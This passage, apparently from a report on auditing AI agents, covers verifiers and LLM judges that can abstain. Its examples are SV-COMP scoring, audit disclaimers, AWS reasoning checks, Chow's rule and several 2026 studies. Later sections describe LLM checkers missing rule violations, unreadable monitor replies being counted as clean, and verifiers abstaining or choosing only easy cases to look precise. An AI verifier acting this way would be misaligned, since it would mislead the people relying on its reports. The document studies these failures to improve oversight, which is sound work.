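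R2, which requires a log entry for every refund, is even harder to monitor. It sets no deadline, so a missing entry could still appear, and an agent that has logged every refund so far could fail to log the next one. The monitor's verdict therefore remains inconclusive forever. If the owners required the entry within a minute of the payment, a monitor could detect a violation as soon as the minute had passed.

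### How SV-COMP scores an "unknown"

If people reward a tool only for the number of questions it answers, its developers have a reason to make it guess. An annual competition for software verifiers uses penalties to prevent this. Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, each verifier receives a program and a specification, and it has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory to find out whether the program satisfies the specification. The points are as follows:

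| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE: the program satisfies the specification | +2 | −32 |
| FALSE: the program violates it | +1 | −16 |
| UNKNOWN | 0 | 0 |

The organisers wanted a wrong answer to lose more points than a right one gains, and they wanted a tool that answers at random to score below zero. If half the programs in a set of tasks are correct, a tool that answers TRUE or FALSE by tossing a coin would lose an average of 11.25 points per task.

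The table also determines how confident a verifier should be before it answers. If $p$ is the probability that the program is correct, answering TRUE earns more on average than answering UNKNOWN when

$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{16}{17} \approx 0.941.$$

The figures for FALSE are half as large, so the same threshold applies. The verifier should be more than 94.1% sure that the program is faulty before answering FALSE.

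Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the competition has used this scoring since 2021, including in 2026, when the verifiers were run on 36,402 tasks with C programs. One verifier, CSeq, finished a category with −12,677 points. A tool that always answered UNKNOWN would have scored 0 and ranked above CSeq, but it would not have won a medal because medals require a positive score.

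In most categories, a verifier that reports a violation must also supply a witness, a file that describes the violation so that another program, called a validator, can check it. Many TRUE answers need a witness too. If no validator confirms a required witness, the verifier gets no points, even when its answer matches the expected one. A reviewer can similarly attach the offending path to every failure they report.

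The validators compete as well, and for most witnesses nobody knows the right answer in advance. Beyer and Strejček explain that the organisers therefore take a vote among the validators that reached a decision. If there are fewer than two such validators, or fewer than 75% of them agree, the organisers declare the task void. This is reasonable for a contest, but a large majority can still be wrong if the validators share a mistake. Developers may challenge the outcome of a vote.

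Two features of SV-COMP's scoring suit a competition better than a report on an agent. First, UNKNOWN covers crashes and time-outs as well as problems that the verifier couldn't decide, so readers can't tell from it what to do next. Second, the penalties don't measure harm. A missed fault loses twice as many points as a false alarm because SV-COMP doubles all the points for TRUE, on the grounds that proving a program correct is harder than finding an error in it. For a shop, a missed fault might cost ten or a hundred times as much as a false alarm.

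### The auditor's disclaimer of opinion

Financial auditors have long faced a problem like the reviewer's. They may find that a company's accounts are wrong, or they may be unable to find out. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, distinguishes these cases and then classifies the problem by how far it extends. An error is material if it is big enough to matter to people who use the accounts. It is pervasive if, for example, it isn't confined to particular items or affects a substantial proportion of the accounts.

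| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor states that they do not express an opinion. They must also write that the company engaged them to audit the accounts, instead of claiming to have audited them, which makes a disclaimer hard to mistake for approval.

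Missing evidence doesn't automatically lead to a disclaimer. If the auditor can't carry out one procedure but gets sufficient evidence from another, the audit hasn't been limited. Similarly, a reviewer who lacks the shop's approval records should check whether the payment provider or the staff's email holds the same facts. If the company's managers are blocking the evidence, the auditor must ask them to stop and, if they refuse, generally tell the people who oversee them. If the gap is serious enough, the auditor may have to withdraw.

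Two other requirements in IRBA's text would improve most reports on software. An auditor who lacks evidence must explain why, and an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other problem that would have changed the opinion. Under the same rule, a software reviewer who reports "undetermined" would still have to report any fault they already know about. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, kept the test for a disclaimer when it revised its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* in May 2026.

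Developers need to know which of an agent's rules passed so they can tell what to repair. However, one auditing requirement seems to count against reporting rule by rule. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not, in the same report, give a clean opinion on one part of them under the same accounting framework. According to IRBA, this would contradict the disclaimer. The concern is fair, because an owner who sees that R4 passed may trust the whole agent more than the evidence allows. But an agent's rules are often easier to separate than the entries in a set of accounts, and the reviewer can reduce the risk by putting the combined verdict above the separate ones.

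### Amazon's seven results

Amazon Web Services sells a check of this sort for text from language models and describes it in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The customer uploads a document of rules, such as a parental leave policy, and the service turns it into logical formulas. Language models then translate each question and answer into the same logic, and the service checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

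The code file AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckResult.h* lists seven results, which fit the three verdicts roughly like this:

| Result | Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Pass | The translated statements follow from the rules |
| INVALID | Failure | They contradict the rules |
| SATISFIABLE | Undetermined | They are consistent with the rules but depend on something unstated |
| IMPOSSIBLE | Undetermined | The premises or the rules contradict one another |
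| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Undetermined | The text has no sufficiently clear translation into logic |
| TOO_COMPLEX | Undetermined | The problem exceeds the service's limits |
| NO_TRANSLATION | Undetermined | The service has no translation to check |

TOO_COMPLEX, SATISFIABLE and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS are more informative than a single UNKNOWN. Someone who gets TOO_COMPLEX can reduce the number of variables or remove exponents from the rules, while someone who gets SATISFIABLE needs to supply the missing facts. The customer sets a confidence threshold for TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that when confidence in the translation falls below this threshold, the service withholds a definite result that might be wrong.

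An IMPOSSIBLE result may point to a fault in the rules. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* defines it as a case in which contradictions prevent any valid conclusion. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example of how people cause this by accident. If a policy simply states that the employee is eligible for parental leave, instead of giving a rule about who is eligible, the service treats everyone as eligible. A question about an ineligible employee then contradicts the policy.

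AWS warns that a VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture. It gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they are allowed to hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may come out as VALID without any error in the logic.

The service also leaves blocking to the customer's own software, which has to act on the findings the service returns. If the invented shop used the service and blocked only INVALID answers, all five undetermined results would go through along with the valid ones.

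### When the verdict rests on a probability

None of this settles what to do with an estimate. Suppose the shop has an LLM judge estimate the probability $p$ that a complaint is reasonable. Passing an unreasonable complaint costs the shop $100, turning down a reasonable one costs $10 in apologies and extra work, and asking a member of staff to decide costs $4. If the member of staff is always right, the average costs are

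$$\text{pass: } 100(1-p) \qquad \text{fail: } 10p \qquad \text{refer: } 4.$$

Passing has an expected loss no greater than referring when $100(1-p) \leq 4$, which means $p \geq 0.96$. The same is true of failing when $10p \leq 4$, which means $p \leq 0.4$. The shop should refer the complaint when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.96.

| Probability that the complaint is reasonable | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
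|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $2.00 | $9.80 | $4 | Pass |
| 0.90 | $10.00 | $9.00 | $4 | Refer |
| 0.50 | $50.00 | $5.00 | $4 | Refer |
| 0.30 | $70.00 | $3.00 | $4 | Fail |

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine for reading printed characters should decline to identify one. In general, if a false pass costs $a$, a false alarm costs $b$ and a review costs $r$, the thresholds are

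$$\text{pass if } p \geq 1 - \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \text{fail if } p \leq \frac{r}{b}.$$

Reviews can also be too expensive to be worth having. Without them, the shop would choose the cheaper of passing and failing. That choice costs most when the two are equal, at $p = 10/11 \approx 0.909$, where each costs about $9.10. If a review costs more than that, it never pays:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{ab}{a+b} = \frac{1000}{110} \approx 9.1.$$

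Given these costs, if the shop has no reviewer, it would do best to reject a complaint that has a 90% chance of being reasonable. The customer may find this outrageous. The $10 doesn't include any wrong done to the customer, and the owners have to decide whether it should.

#### Reviewers who make mistakes

Staff aren't always right either. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a reviewer passes something wrong, and $\beta$ the probability that a reviewer fails something right. Referring a complaint then costs

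$$4 + 100\alpha(1-p) + 10\beta p.$$

Comparing this with the costs of passing and failing gives new thresholds:

| Reviewer's error rate in each direction | Refer when $p$ is between | Most that a review is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 and 0.96 | $9.10 |
| 10% | 0.74 and 0.95 | $7.30 |
| 25% | 0.89 and 0.92 | $4.50 |
| 30% | Never | $3.60 |

The last column is $9.1 \times (1 - \alpha - \beta)$. The range shrinks mainly at its lower end, because the reviewer may now approve a doubtful complaint, at a cost of $100. At $p = 0.7$, the shop should refer a complaint if the reviewer is perfect, but fail it outright if the error rates are 10%.

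Even these figures may overstate the reviewer's accuracy. The formula uses the same error rates for every complaint, but the shop refers the ones that are hard to judge, and people probably make more mistakes on those. A reviewer who handles 300 complaints in an afternoon may also do worse than one who handles ten. The shop could estimate the rates by having a second person judge some of the referred complaints without seeing the first decision, although two people can make the same mistake.

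#### Scores that are not probabilities

Chow's rule works only if the judge's rating is a real probability. About 97% of the complaints that the judge rates at 0.97 should turn out to be reasonable. If only 90% do, each pass costs the shop $10 on average instead of the $3 it expected, and the shop should have paid $4 for a review.

Many verifiers produce numbers between 0 and 1 that don't meet this condition. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes one, built to choose between candidate answers, that is unusually careful about missing evidence. For each criterion, a language model divides its judgement among "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". The verifier ignores judgements that are entirely "unknown" or cite no evidence, and combines the rest into a score for the criterion. It then multiplies the scores of all the required criteria. Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that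 the product hasn't been shown to be the probability that the answer meets them all.

A criterion whose judgements are all unknown keeps the starting value that the designers gave it, so part of the total score rests on no evidence. The total also depends on how finely the requirements are divided. One criterion with a score of 0.97 would clear a threshold of 0.96, but if its author splits it in two and each half scores 0.97, the product is 0.94 and the same answer falls short. The system sensibly counts unresolved judgements separately, and if there are enough of them, it looks for better answers whatever the total is.

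The chance that at least one estimated pass is wrong also grows with the number of properties checked, so a list of such passes isn't enough to pass the whole design. The report should mark which passes are estimates and apply the threshold to the probability that all of them are correct.

Chow's rule also minimises only the average cost over many cases. It suits small refunds, where the shop can absorb a few mistakes, but it is a poor guide for a payment that could bankrupt the shop. Nor does it justify breaking a law in 4% of cases. Whether language models abstain at the right times is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

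### The report on the refund agent

After finding two more facts in the code, the reviewer of the invented shop can now write the report. The router compares each refund individually with $200, as the old R1 seemed to require. The refund tool looks up the order number in the shop's database before paying, and refuses the payment if the number isn't there.

The report opens with the combined verdict, which is a failure. It gives the date and the fingerprint of the workflow file, so that nobody applies it to a later version by mistake. The separate verdicts follow:

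| Rule | Property checked | Assumptions | Verdict | Reason | Who must decide | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A person approves, beforehand, any payment that takes a customer's 30-day total above $200 | The code that the reviewer read is the code in use | Failure | One customer can receive two refunds of $150 in a week without approval | Nobody, for this verdict; Dana, if she wants an exception for small extra payments | A change to the router, the refund tool or R1 |
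| R2 | Every refund has a log entry | The workflow graph matches the software | Undetermined | Missing evidence: every normal run reaches the log step, but no test covers a crash just after payment | The developer supplies the test; the owners set a deadline for the entry | A change to the payment step, the log or the way the software restarts |
| R3 | The agent refunds only reasonable complaints | None, since no fixed check applies | Undetermined | A question of judgement | The owners, or staff they authorise | Once somebody has judged it, a change to the language model, the instructions or the criteria |
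| R4 | The order exists | An order exists if it has a row in the database; money leaves only through the refund tool | Pass | The tool refuses any number that isn't in the database | Dana, who has confirmed that cancelled orders count | A change to the refund tool or the database, or a new way to pay |

R1 fails whether "customer" means an account or a person, because the counterexample involves one person with one account. A pass would depend on which meaning is intended, so once the developer has corrected the router, the reviewer will have to either ask Dana about people with two accounts or limit the property to payments on a single account and state that limit in the table.

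R4 covers less than an owner might assume, since it still passes if the agent picks somebody else's order. If the owners also want the order to belong to the person complaining, they need a fifth rule. Until they write one, the report should list that requirement as unchecked.

Suppose the developer repairs the router and has the refund tool record each payment and its log entry in a single step, so that a crash can't separate them. When the reviewer repeats the checks, R1 and R2 pass, but the combined verdict only improves from failure to undetermined, because R3 is still open. Staff could judge a sample of the agent's decisions to estimate how often it is right about complaints. The owners would then have to choose an acceptable error rate.

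They can also choose to run the agent before anyone has done this, perhaps with a $50 limit on each refund. The reviewer should record that decision next to the verdict on R3, with Dana's name and the date, and leave the verdict as "undetermined".

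## Whether automated verifiers decline when they should

The owners of the invented shop could let a program write the next report on their refund agent, but only if it returns "undetermined" when the evidence supports neither a pass nor a failure. Such a program can err by giving verdicts without enough evidence or by withholding verdicts that the evidence supports. Researchers have measured both faults, though mostly on single answers, claims or actions.

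### A verifier for financial answers

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, describe a verifier for agents that answer questions about companies' accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's working. For each number the agent used, it records the period, the unit and the company, and quotes the passage that contains the number.
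2. A fixed program looks for each quote in the evidence. It discards any quote that it can't find or that doesn't contain the number.
3. Fixed rules select the checks that apply. These cover the dates of the documents, the sources of the numbers, whether the numbers are comparable, the accounting, and the definition of the quantity in question.
4. A gate accepts the answer if every applicable check passes, rejects it if any check establishes a violation, and abstains in all other cases.

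The gate also abstains if no check applies, so an answer can't pass merely because there was nothing to test.

The checks are based on mistakes that agents had made. Guan and colleagues took 190 wrong answers from a public collection of agents' financial analyses and sorted them by their earliest cause:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The source was missing, wrong or didn't support the number | 145 | 76.3% |
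| The agent used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| The numbers were not comparable | 8 | 4.2% |
| The period was wrong | 3 | 1.6% |
| The arithmetic, a sign or an accounting identity was wrong | 2 | 1.1% |

A program that only reran the agents' calculations would therefore have caught very few of these errors. In one case, someone asked how important a certain division was to Caterpillar. The agent calculated the division's revenue as a share of the company's total revenue. It did the arithmetic correctly and got 19.1%, but it should have used the combined revenue of the segments that Caterpillar reports on, which gives 17.5%.

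A language model assigned the causes, using one call per answer, and nobody checked its labels. The shares are therefore rough, but arithmetic could be a common cause only if the labels were very wrong.

Guan and colleagues then ran the verifier on all 357 answers in the collection and compared it with an LLM judge:

| Verifier | Verdict | Right answers (167) | Wrong answers (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
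| FinVerify | Accept | 69 | 21 |
| FinVerify | Reject | 65 | 135 |
| FinVerify | Abstain | 33 | 34 |
| LLM judge | Accept | 155 | 120 |
| LLM judge | Reject | 12 | 69 |
| LLM judge | Abstain | 0 | 1 |

Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were right (its precision), compared with 56.4% for the judge. FinVerify abstained on 67 answers, so its coverage was 81.2%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the judge's instructions allowed only acceptance or rejection, and it couldn't see the tables from company filings that FinVerify used. Guan and colleagues also based their checks on the same 190 wrong answers they used in the test, so the checks may perform worse on new ones.

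FinVerify's rejections are more worrying, because it should reject an answer only when it has established a violation, but 65 of its 200 rejections were of right answers. Its rules are fixed, but a language model prepares the facts they run on, so a correct rule can reject a correct answer if the model recorded the wrong year. FinVerify also rejects answers that omit something the question required, and a model decides what was required. Guan and colleagues don't analyse which of these caused the false rejections. Until somebody does, a person should check each rejection before reporting it as a failure.

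#### Where official filings supply the facts

FinVerify did much better on the XBRLFiling benchmark, which asks for subtotals in the accounts of US companies. These companies file machine-readable figures with the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with the formulas that connect each total with its parts.

One answer gave Texas Instruments' total current assets as $8,946 million. It correctly added four figures from the filing but left out $4,804 million of inventory, which the company's own five-part formula includes. The correct total was $13,750 million. FinVerify rejected the answer because of this omission, although it passed every other applicable check.

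The results on all five benchmarks show how much the available evidence matters:

| Benchmark | FinVerify's coverage | FinVerify's precision | LLM judge's precision | Precision of accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 99.3% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 83.9% |
| TAT-QA | 93.5% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| FinQA | 86.2% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 74.6% | 87.9% | 69.7% | 67.2% |
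| Agents' analyses | 81.2% | 76.7% | 56.4% | 46.8% |

On XBRLFiling, the judge's precision was almost as high as FinVerify's, but it achieved this by rejecting 247 of the 501 right answers. FinVerify rejected 17, a difference that precision alone would not show.

FinVerify added little on TAT-QA and FinQA, which supply only a passage and a table. On TAT-QA it rejected 4 wrong answers and 13 right ones, so most of its rejections were mistaken. On both benchmarks, accepting every answer would have been correct slightly more often than FinVerify was on the answers it decided.

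FinVerify still accepted four answers on FinanceBench-67 that the benchmark counts as wrong. One of them was 20.0, where the reference answer was a sentence containing "approximately $20 billion", so the label may be as much at fault as the verifier. Guan and colleagues also warn that an answer can pass if it is internally consistent but concerns the wrong item in the accounts. They don't examine the 21 wrong answers that passed among the agents' analyses.

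### A small pilot of an agent that can stop

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes an agent that either returns an answer that passed its checks or declines to answer and names the check that stopped it. The pilot used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that require connecting four facts.

Without the checks, the agent never gave an answer. It kept searching until it reached a limit of 12 steps or, when the researchers removed that limit, until the company hosting the model refused further requests. With the checks, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two.

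The sample is too small to support much. The ten runs consisted of five questions asked twice, and the second attempt repeated the first exactly, so the agent answered four questions out of five. Afoud and Wu also report inconsistent results for another version, which planned its steps in advance. They say it repeated itself exactly too, but they credit it with one correct run out of ten, and five pairs of identical runs can only produce an even number of correct ones.

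The versions with checks also had simple controls, one of which stopped the agent from repeating an action. Afoud and Wu admit that this control alone might have prevented the endless searching. No version of the agent gave a wrong answer, so the pilot can't show whether abstaining prevented wrong answers.

The pilot exposed one badly designed judge, a language model that reviewed the agent's plans. It rejected all five, repeatedly on the grounds that a plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no rewrite could have met that requirement.

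### Judges that choose a side

An LLM judge may give a definite verdict even when its instructions allow a better one. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked judges to label factual claims as supported, refuted, conflicting (the evidence substantially supported and substantially undermined the claim) or insufficient (the evidence settled nothing).

The test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, and gave the judges evidence that people had already collected, so an incomplete search by a judge couldn't lead it to choose the wrong side. Xu also made "conflicting" hard to overlook by writing a prompt that listed four situations that called for it, told the judges not to reduce such cases to a single side, and gave three worked examples.

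The judges still chose a side in many cases where the benchmark's label was "conflicting" or "insufficient":

| Judge | Chose a side on 150 "conflicting" claims | Chose a side on 35 "insufficient" claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

When Xu replaced the detailed instructions with a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the rates on conflicting claims rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. Listing "undetermined" as a permitted verdict is therefore a weak safeguard. Explaining when to use it helps a great deal but does not solve the problem.

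Two of the four judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu showed each judge the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained substantial support and substantial opposition, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had originally chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a test of whether this method worked on them, so Xu drew no conclusion about them. A direct question can lead a model to detect something it missed earlier, so the result doesn't prove that either judge had detected the conflict when it chose a side.

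A confidence threshold that blocked most of these mistakes would also have blocked many correct verdicts. In an earlier panel of three judges, mean confidence was 0.902 when the panel wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim and 0.933 when it correctly chose one on a one-sided claim.

Majority voting contributed to 13 of the panel's 27 mistakes, in which two judges outvoted a third that had declined to choose a side. Under a stricter rule, a single vote for "conflicting" was enough to stop the panel from choosing a side. This lowered the error rate on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

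These rates depend on the benchmark's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" ones. One claim labeled "conflicting" is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refuted", and many careful readers would probably agree. An auditor would have to settle such cases with the people who wrote the labels before counting them as errors.

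#### An option to defer

Letting a verifier defer can also change its answers without improving its judgement. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, gave language models lists of planned actions to accept or reject, and matched each flawed plan with a correct one that differed in a single action. When the models reviewed eight actions at once, they rejected nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B rejected 97.0% of the flawed plans and 93.5% of the correct ones. Allowing the models to defer turned many rejections into deferrals but didn't restore their ability to tell flawed plans from correct ones.

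The deferrals may still have been an improvement. In 18 of 19 deferrals on correct plans, the stated reason was that the verifier needed information that earlier actions would have produced, and that information was in fact missing. "Undetermined" was more accurate than a rejection, but either result left someone else to check the plan.

### Abstaining because the prompt suggests it

A prompt can also make models abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems in which a statement was definitely true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option that was never correct.

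DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were tested on 1,000 problems. When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, abstaining on 69.4% of the problems in one of the two collections.

When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, either "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose it almost as often. In one response, a model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

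Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could often have answered the problems they declined. When they removed the extra option and asked again, the models got about 66% right. But guessing gives 50% on a true-or-false question. If a model knew the answers to a share $k$ of these problems and guessed the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 0.32.$$

On this simple assumption, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined, and abstaining was reasonable on the others. Their 66% accuracy is also far below the 94.1% confidence a verifier should have before answering under SV-COMP's scoring. The experiment is good evidence that an extra option changes how often models abstain, but weaker evidence that most of the abstentions were mistakes.

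The models' explanations for abstaining were also unreliable. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models answered that nobody could, although every problem had a definite answer. If a verifier reports that a rule is ambiguous, somebody should therefore confirm the ambiguity before the owners rewrite the rule.

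These experiments tested models that answered questions, and a model that judges other people's work may behave differently. The effect also shrank in larger models. Still, a change to the prompt considerably altered the abstention rate both for Xu's judges, which abstained too little, and for these models, which abstained too much.

### Replies that nobody can read

A verifier sometimes returns a reply that the surrounding software can't interpret, perhaps because it is cut off or in the wrong format. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to count such replies in *Signed but Not Safe*. They studied systems in which one agent reads a user's request and passes the requirements to other agents, the last of which makes a decision. An LLM checker then passed the decision or flagged it as breaking a requirement.

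Chen and colleagues counted a checker's reply as no flag if the software couldn't read it, because a monitor that produces no verdict wouldn't stop anything. This is realistic for many systems, and they counted unreadable replies separately. A system that used the same rule without that separate count would report an unchecked decision as a clean one.

Suppose the invented shop has an LLM checker review 1,000 refunds, 50 of which break a rule, and 10% of its replies are unreadable. Then 100 refunds go through without a verdict, and about five of them break a rule if unreadable replies are equally common for good and bad refunds. The report lists all 100 as "no problem found". If the shop recorded them as undetermined instead, staff could look at them.

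Xu made the opposite choice when two replies from Claude Sonnet 5 contained no usable verdict, and counted both as declining to choose a side. This was cautious for Xu's purpose because it could only lower the reported error rate. But an audit of how well a verifier abstains needs a separate category for unreadable replies, because counting them as abstentions would give the verifier credit for a malfunction.

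Chen and colleagues also compared the LLM checker with a deterministic check on the same decisions. Of 61 decisions by the model Qwen3-8B that broke a requirement, the deterministic check flagged 48 and the LLM checker flagged 36. All 61 came from runs in which the agents had also received misleading text. The deterministic check missed the other 13 because its list of requirements, which a language model had written, was sometimes wrong.

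### How to audit a verifier that can abstain

An audit needs test cases with known correct verdicts, and for some of them that verdict must be "undetermined". FinVerify's benchmarks label every answer right or wrong, so they can show how often FinVerify abstained, but no abstention could count as correct.

The reviewer can make such cases from the invented shop by changing one fact at a time. In one version of a $500 refund, the record shows that a staff member approved it before the payment, so R1 passes. In another, the approval came an hour after the payment, so R1 fails. In a third, the reviewer removes the approval record and every other trace of the approval, so the right verdict is "undetermined". If a verifier returns the same verdict for all three, the evidence about approval has no effect on its verdict.

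Here are invented results for two verifiers on 100 cases:

| Right verdict | Cases | Verifier A: pass / failure / undetermined | Verifier B: pass / failure / undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40 | 36 / 1 / 3 | 18 / 0 / 22 |
| Failure | 40 | 2 / 35 / 3 | 0 / 20 / 20 |
| Undetermined | 20 | 9 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Only 36 of Verifier A's 47 passes (76.6%) are right, mainly because it passed nine cases in the last row, which nobody could have settled from the evidence. If the audit had left out that row, Verifier A would look excellent, with 74 of 80 cases decided and 36 of 38 passes (94.7%) right.

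Verifier B made no mistakes, but it declined to decide 42 of the 80 cases that had definite answers. It also passed only 18 cases, too few to show that false passes are rare. If its true rate of false passes were $q$, the chance of seeing none in 18 passes would be $(1-q)^{18}$. This falls to 5% only when $q$ is about 15%, so the audit can't rule out that one pass in seven is wrong.

#### Precision and coverage together

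A verifier can raise its precision by deciding only the easiest cases, so a fair comparison holds coverage equal. Xu compared two ways of filtering the panel's verdicts, both of which left verdicts on about 28% of the claims. The first kept only high-confidence verdicts, and 20.7% of those were wrong. The second also removed verdicts when a separate check found mixed evidence, and 20.0% of the rest were wrong. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 8.4 percentage points better to 6.6 points worse with the extra check, so the check had no proven benefit at that coverage. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that FinVerify still needs a comparison like this.

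#### The cases it declined

The auditor should also inspect the abstentions. FinVerify abstained on 67 of the agents' answers, and 34 of those (51%) were wrong, compared with 53% of all answers in the collection. A program that abstained on 67 answers at random would have picked about the same proportion of wrong answers.

This doesn't mean FinVerify abstained at random, because evidence can be missing for a right answer as easily as for a wrong one. To find out whether it was right to abstain, someone would have to read the evidence for each declined answer and decide whether it was enough for a verdict. They could also compare the verifier's stated reason for declining with what was missing.

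#### Abstaining to avoid error

A verifier that always abstains never passes incorrect work. Developers may unintentionally make a verifier abstain more often, especially if people complain about false passes and nobody counts the cases it declines to judge. An auditor can detect this by including some easy cases and reporting how much correct work the verifier passes.

Chen and colleagues reported both. In 48 tasks without any interference, Qwen3-8B produced these results:

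| Check on the final decision | Correct decisions carried out | Decisions carried out that broke a requirement | Abstained | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM checker | 17 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| Deterministic check | 23 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

The deterministic check reduced the number of broken requirements from 27 to 7, but correct decisions rose only from 21 to 23, so most of the gain in safety came from taking no action. That may be what a bank wants, but it may be useless to a shop with customers waiting.

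#### The same verifier in another setting

An audit result may not apply to other kinds of cases. On AVeriTeC, gpt-oss-120b chose a side on conflicting claims more often than the other three judges. On a second collection, which Xu built by combining opposing passages from Wikipedia, it did so least often, at 24.0%. Xu also reports that the model's rates changed with the service hosting it.

The shop should therefore test a verifier on its own refunds, using the exact prompt and hosting service it plans to use. It should repeat some cases with the prompt reworded and the order of the verdicts changed. If rewording one sentence raises the share of "undetermined" verdicts from 10% to 40%, the verdicts depend too heavily on how that sentence is worded.

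### From single answers to whole designs

None of these studies tested a verifier on a whole agent design, including its instructions, permissions, workflow and rules. FinVerify judged answers about accounts, Xu's judges labelled claims, and Chen and colleagues checked decisions about a few settings. A verifier could do well at these tasks and still miss faults that arise when the parts of a design interact.

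One failure in Afoud and Wu's pilot was of this kind. The agent had to identify an Italian navigator through a chain of clues. One step returned a person's name, and the next step treated it as the name of a region and looked for an explorer of that region's coast. Each result passed its own checks because it was present, had the expected form and appeared in the text the agent had found. No check compared one step's result with what the next step needed.

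In the invented shop, a lookup could find a real order while a member of staff approved a refund for a different one. Separate checks of the lookup and the approval would both pass. Only a check that compared the two order numbers would reveal the fault.

Testing verifiers on whole designs would require a collection of designs that other people had built for real use, with faults that experts had confirmed. Some would need to contain rules whose meaning the designers had never decided. The right verdict on those rules is "undetermined" until the designers decide what they mean, so whoever compiled the collection would have to ask them rather than rely on the finished files alone.

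The studies also report how many cases a verifier hands over to people, but not what those people do with them. If the shop's staff approve every undetermined refund without reading it, the result for customers and owners will be the same as if the verifier had passed them all.
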